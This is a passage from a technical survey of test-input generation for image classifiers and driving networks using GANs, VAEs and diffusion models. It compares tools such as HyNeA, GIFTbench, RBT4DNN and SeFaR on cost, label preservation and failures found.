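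Even the diffusion model changed the class of nearly half its valid teddy bear images. The program used a guidance scale of 3.5 to make seeds but 1.4 during the search, which reduced the prompt's influence and may have made it easier for images to drift into another class. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps reduce label preservation in general, but on SVHN the diffusion model's label preservation rate fell from 58% to 18% with larger steps.

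### What a true failure costs

The diffusion model is much slower than the other generators. On MNIST, it takes 961 milliseconds to generate one image, compared with 0.27 for the VAE. On ImageNet, the times are 1,946 milliseconds for the diffusion model, 21 for the GAN and 12 for the VAE.

If the program decodes the 25 vectors one after another, an average diffusion search for a misclassified pizza takes about ten minutes, and a GAN search takes 25 seconds. Allowing for the images that people rejected, finding each true failure takes about 12 minutes with the diffusion model and one minute with the GAN. However, people have fewer images to check per true failure with the diffusion model, since they confirmed 86% of its misclassified pizzas and only 44% of the GAN's.

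Training time depends on whether a pretrained model is available. The ImageNet GAN took 21,600 minutes (15 days) to train, whereas adapting the pretrained Stable Diffusion model to a single class took 30 minutes. A tester who needed all 1,000 classes would have to repeat or extend the adaptation.

### Steering diffusion with a second network

Random changes to a diffusion model's starting noise give a search little control over the picture. In HyNeA, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, follow the classifier's gradient instead. They adapt ControlNet, a method that attaches a trainable copy of some of a diffusion model's layers to the original model. If F<sub>j</sub> is an original layer and G<sub>j</sub> the corresponding layer of the copy, each step computes

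$$z^{(j)}=F_j(z^{(j-1)})+\gamma\,G_j(z_c^{(j-1)}),$$

where z<sub>c</sub> also contains a control signal. The original layers never change, and γ starts at 0, so at first the copy has no effect. ControlNet normally learns from pairs of pictures and control signals, such as a street scene and a map of its objects. HyNeA needs no such pairs, because it trains a new copy for every test image:

1. Generate a picture from random noise and check that the classifier gives it the requested class.
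2. Feed the classifier's prediction into the copy as the control signal, and generate the picture again.
3. Compute a loss that is high when the picture has moved far from the first one or when the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class is low.
4. Follow the gradient back through the classifier and the denoising steps, and adjust the copy's weights.
5. Repeat until the classifier's answer changes.

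On ten ImageNet classes and three classifiers, HyNeA succeeded every time and always produced the intended kind of error. It averaged 17 to 25 classifier evaluations per image, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry and 282 to 700 for GIFTbench's diffusion search. Its advantage in running time was smaller, because following the gradient through a diffusion model is slow. HyNeA took 64 to 98 seconds per image, Mimicry 109 to 121, and GIFTbench 190 to 213. Unlike the other two, HyNeA requires white-box access.

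Twenty people judged a sample of the ImageNet pictures, each seeing one of two batches:

| Tool | Images judged | Label preserved | Realism, from 0 to 1 | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 20 | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |

HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is too large to dismiss, but the figure for GIFTbench comes from only four pictures. HyNeA's high rate is probably due partly to the old rule of staying close to the seed, since its loss penalises changes to the pixels. The changes were still noticeable, with an average LPIPS distance of about 0.3 from the original picture.

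Weissl and colleagues also compared image-quality scores with human ratings for nine learning rates. FID tracked perceived realism well, with a rank correlation of 0.82. A related score did not in Fazlija and colleagues' study of attacks. Weissl and colleagues' image sets came from one generator and were the same size, which removes one source of distortion.

### Tests from written requirements

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written requirement with a precondition and a postcondition, which can express a wider range of expected answers than a requested class. One example, based on Virginia's traffic law, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the driving network shall not accelerate. The law is stricter than this requirement, so a network that breaks the requirement also breaks the law.

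RBT4DNN turns the requirement into tests in four steps:

1. Label the training images with the terms used in the requirement, such as "within 10 metres". For driving scenes, a program reads these terms from a graph of the vehicles and lanes. For photographs, a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions.
2. Select the images that meet the precondition.
3. Train Flux, a text-to-image diffusion model, further on those images, with the precondition as the prompt.
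4. Generate new images and check whether the network's outputs satisfy the postcondition.

The postcondition serves as the oracle and can allow many answers. For a picture of an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, an ImageNet classifier passes if it labels the picture as any of 59 kinds of bird. But the oracle works only if the generated image meets the precondition. According to automatic classifiers, 91.9% of the images did so across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, but the average for the seven driving requirements was 82.3%.

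Mozumder and colleagues generated 1,000 tests for each of the 19 requirements and found failures for 17. They examined 30 failing images for each of the ten cases with pass rates below 90% and reported false-positive rates below 11.5%. These rates are percentages of all tests rather than of the failures. If 10% of tests fail and 40% of those failures are false, the false-positive rate is 4%.

For the requirement that the car accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead, the reported failure rate was 11.3%, but none of the 30 failing images met the precondition. All of them showed a vehicle close ahead, so the network was right not to accelerate. When the team removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the training data and retrained the generator, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image did not meet the precondition either.

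Another requirement was that the car should slow down when a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network often violated this requirement on images that met the precondition, but in the failing images that the team examined, the light was far down the road. The images were correct but the requirement was too broad, so the team suggests adding a distance limit.

On ImageNet, three classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests for four animal groups. Many of the insect images that all three got wrong, such as one of a moth on a daisy, also showed a large flower. Answering "daisy" fails the test, but it is reasonable for a classifier that can give only one label.

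### Changing one feature of a driving scene

RBT4DNN generates a new scene for every test, so a failure does not show which feature caused it. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from images on which the network meets the requirement and uses a diffusion model to change one feature that should not matter, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. A vision-language model then looks for features that the failing images share, and the next round tests those features in more detail.

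In the driving example, changing the vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal, or turning it into a truck, consistently led to failures. Teal was not on the testers' original list. In another example, a network that detects large rocks in pictures from Mars rovers failed when the diffusion model added a dust storm, a condition missing from the available data. SeFaR assumes that each edit leaves the precondition intact. If an edit also moved the vehicle to 15 metres away, accelerating would no longer break the requirement.

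*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) applies such edits inside the Udacity driving simulator. It covers 52 conditions in six categories, excluding any that would change the correct driving action. One diffusion model edits the whole camera image to follow an instruction, a second redraws part of the image, and a third does the same while following the original outlines.

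HyNeA has also generated street scenes to test YOLOv8, a network that locates and names objects. Weissl and colleagues made 50 scenes and tried to change the network's five most confident detections in each. HyNeA changed all of them, and GIFTbench's search changed 72%. HyNeA took an average of 113 seconds per scene, compared with 175 for GIFTbench. The human study did not include these scenes, so some of the cars and pedestrians that YOLOv8 missed may have no longer been in the images.
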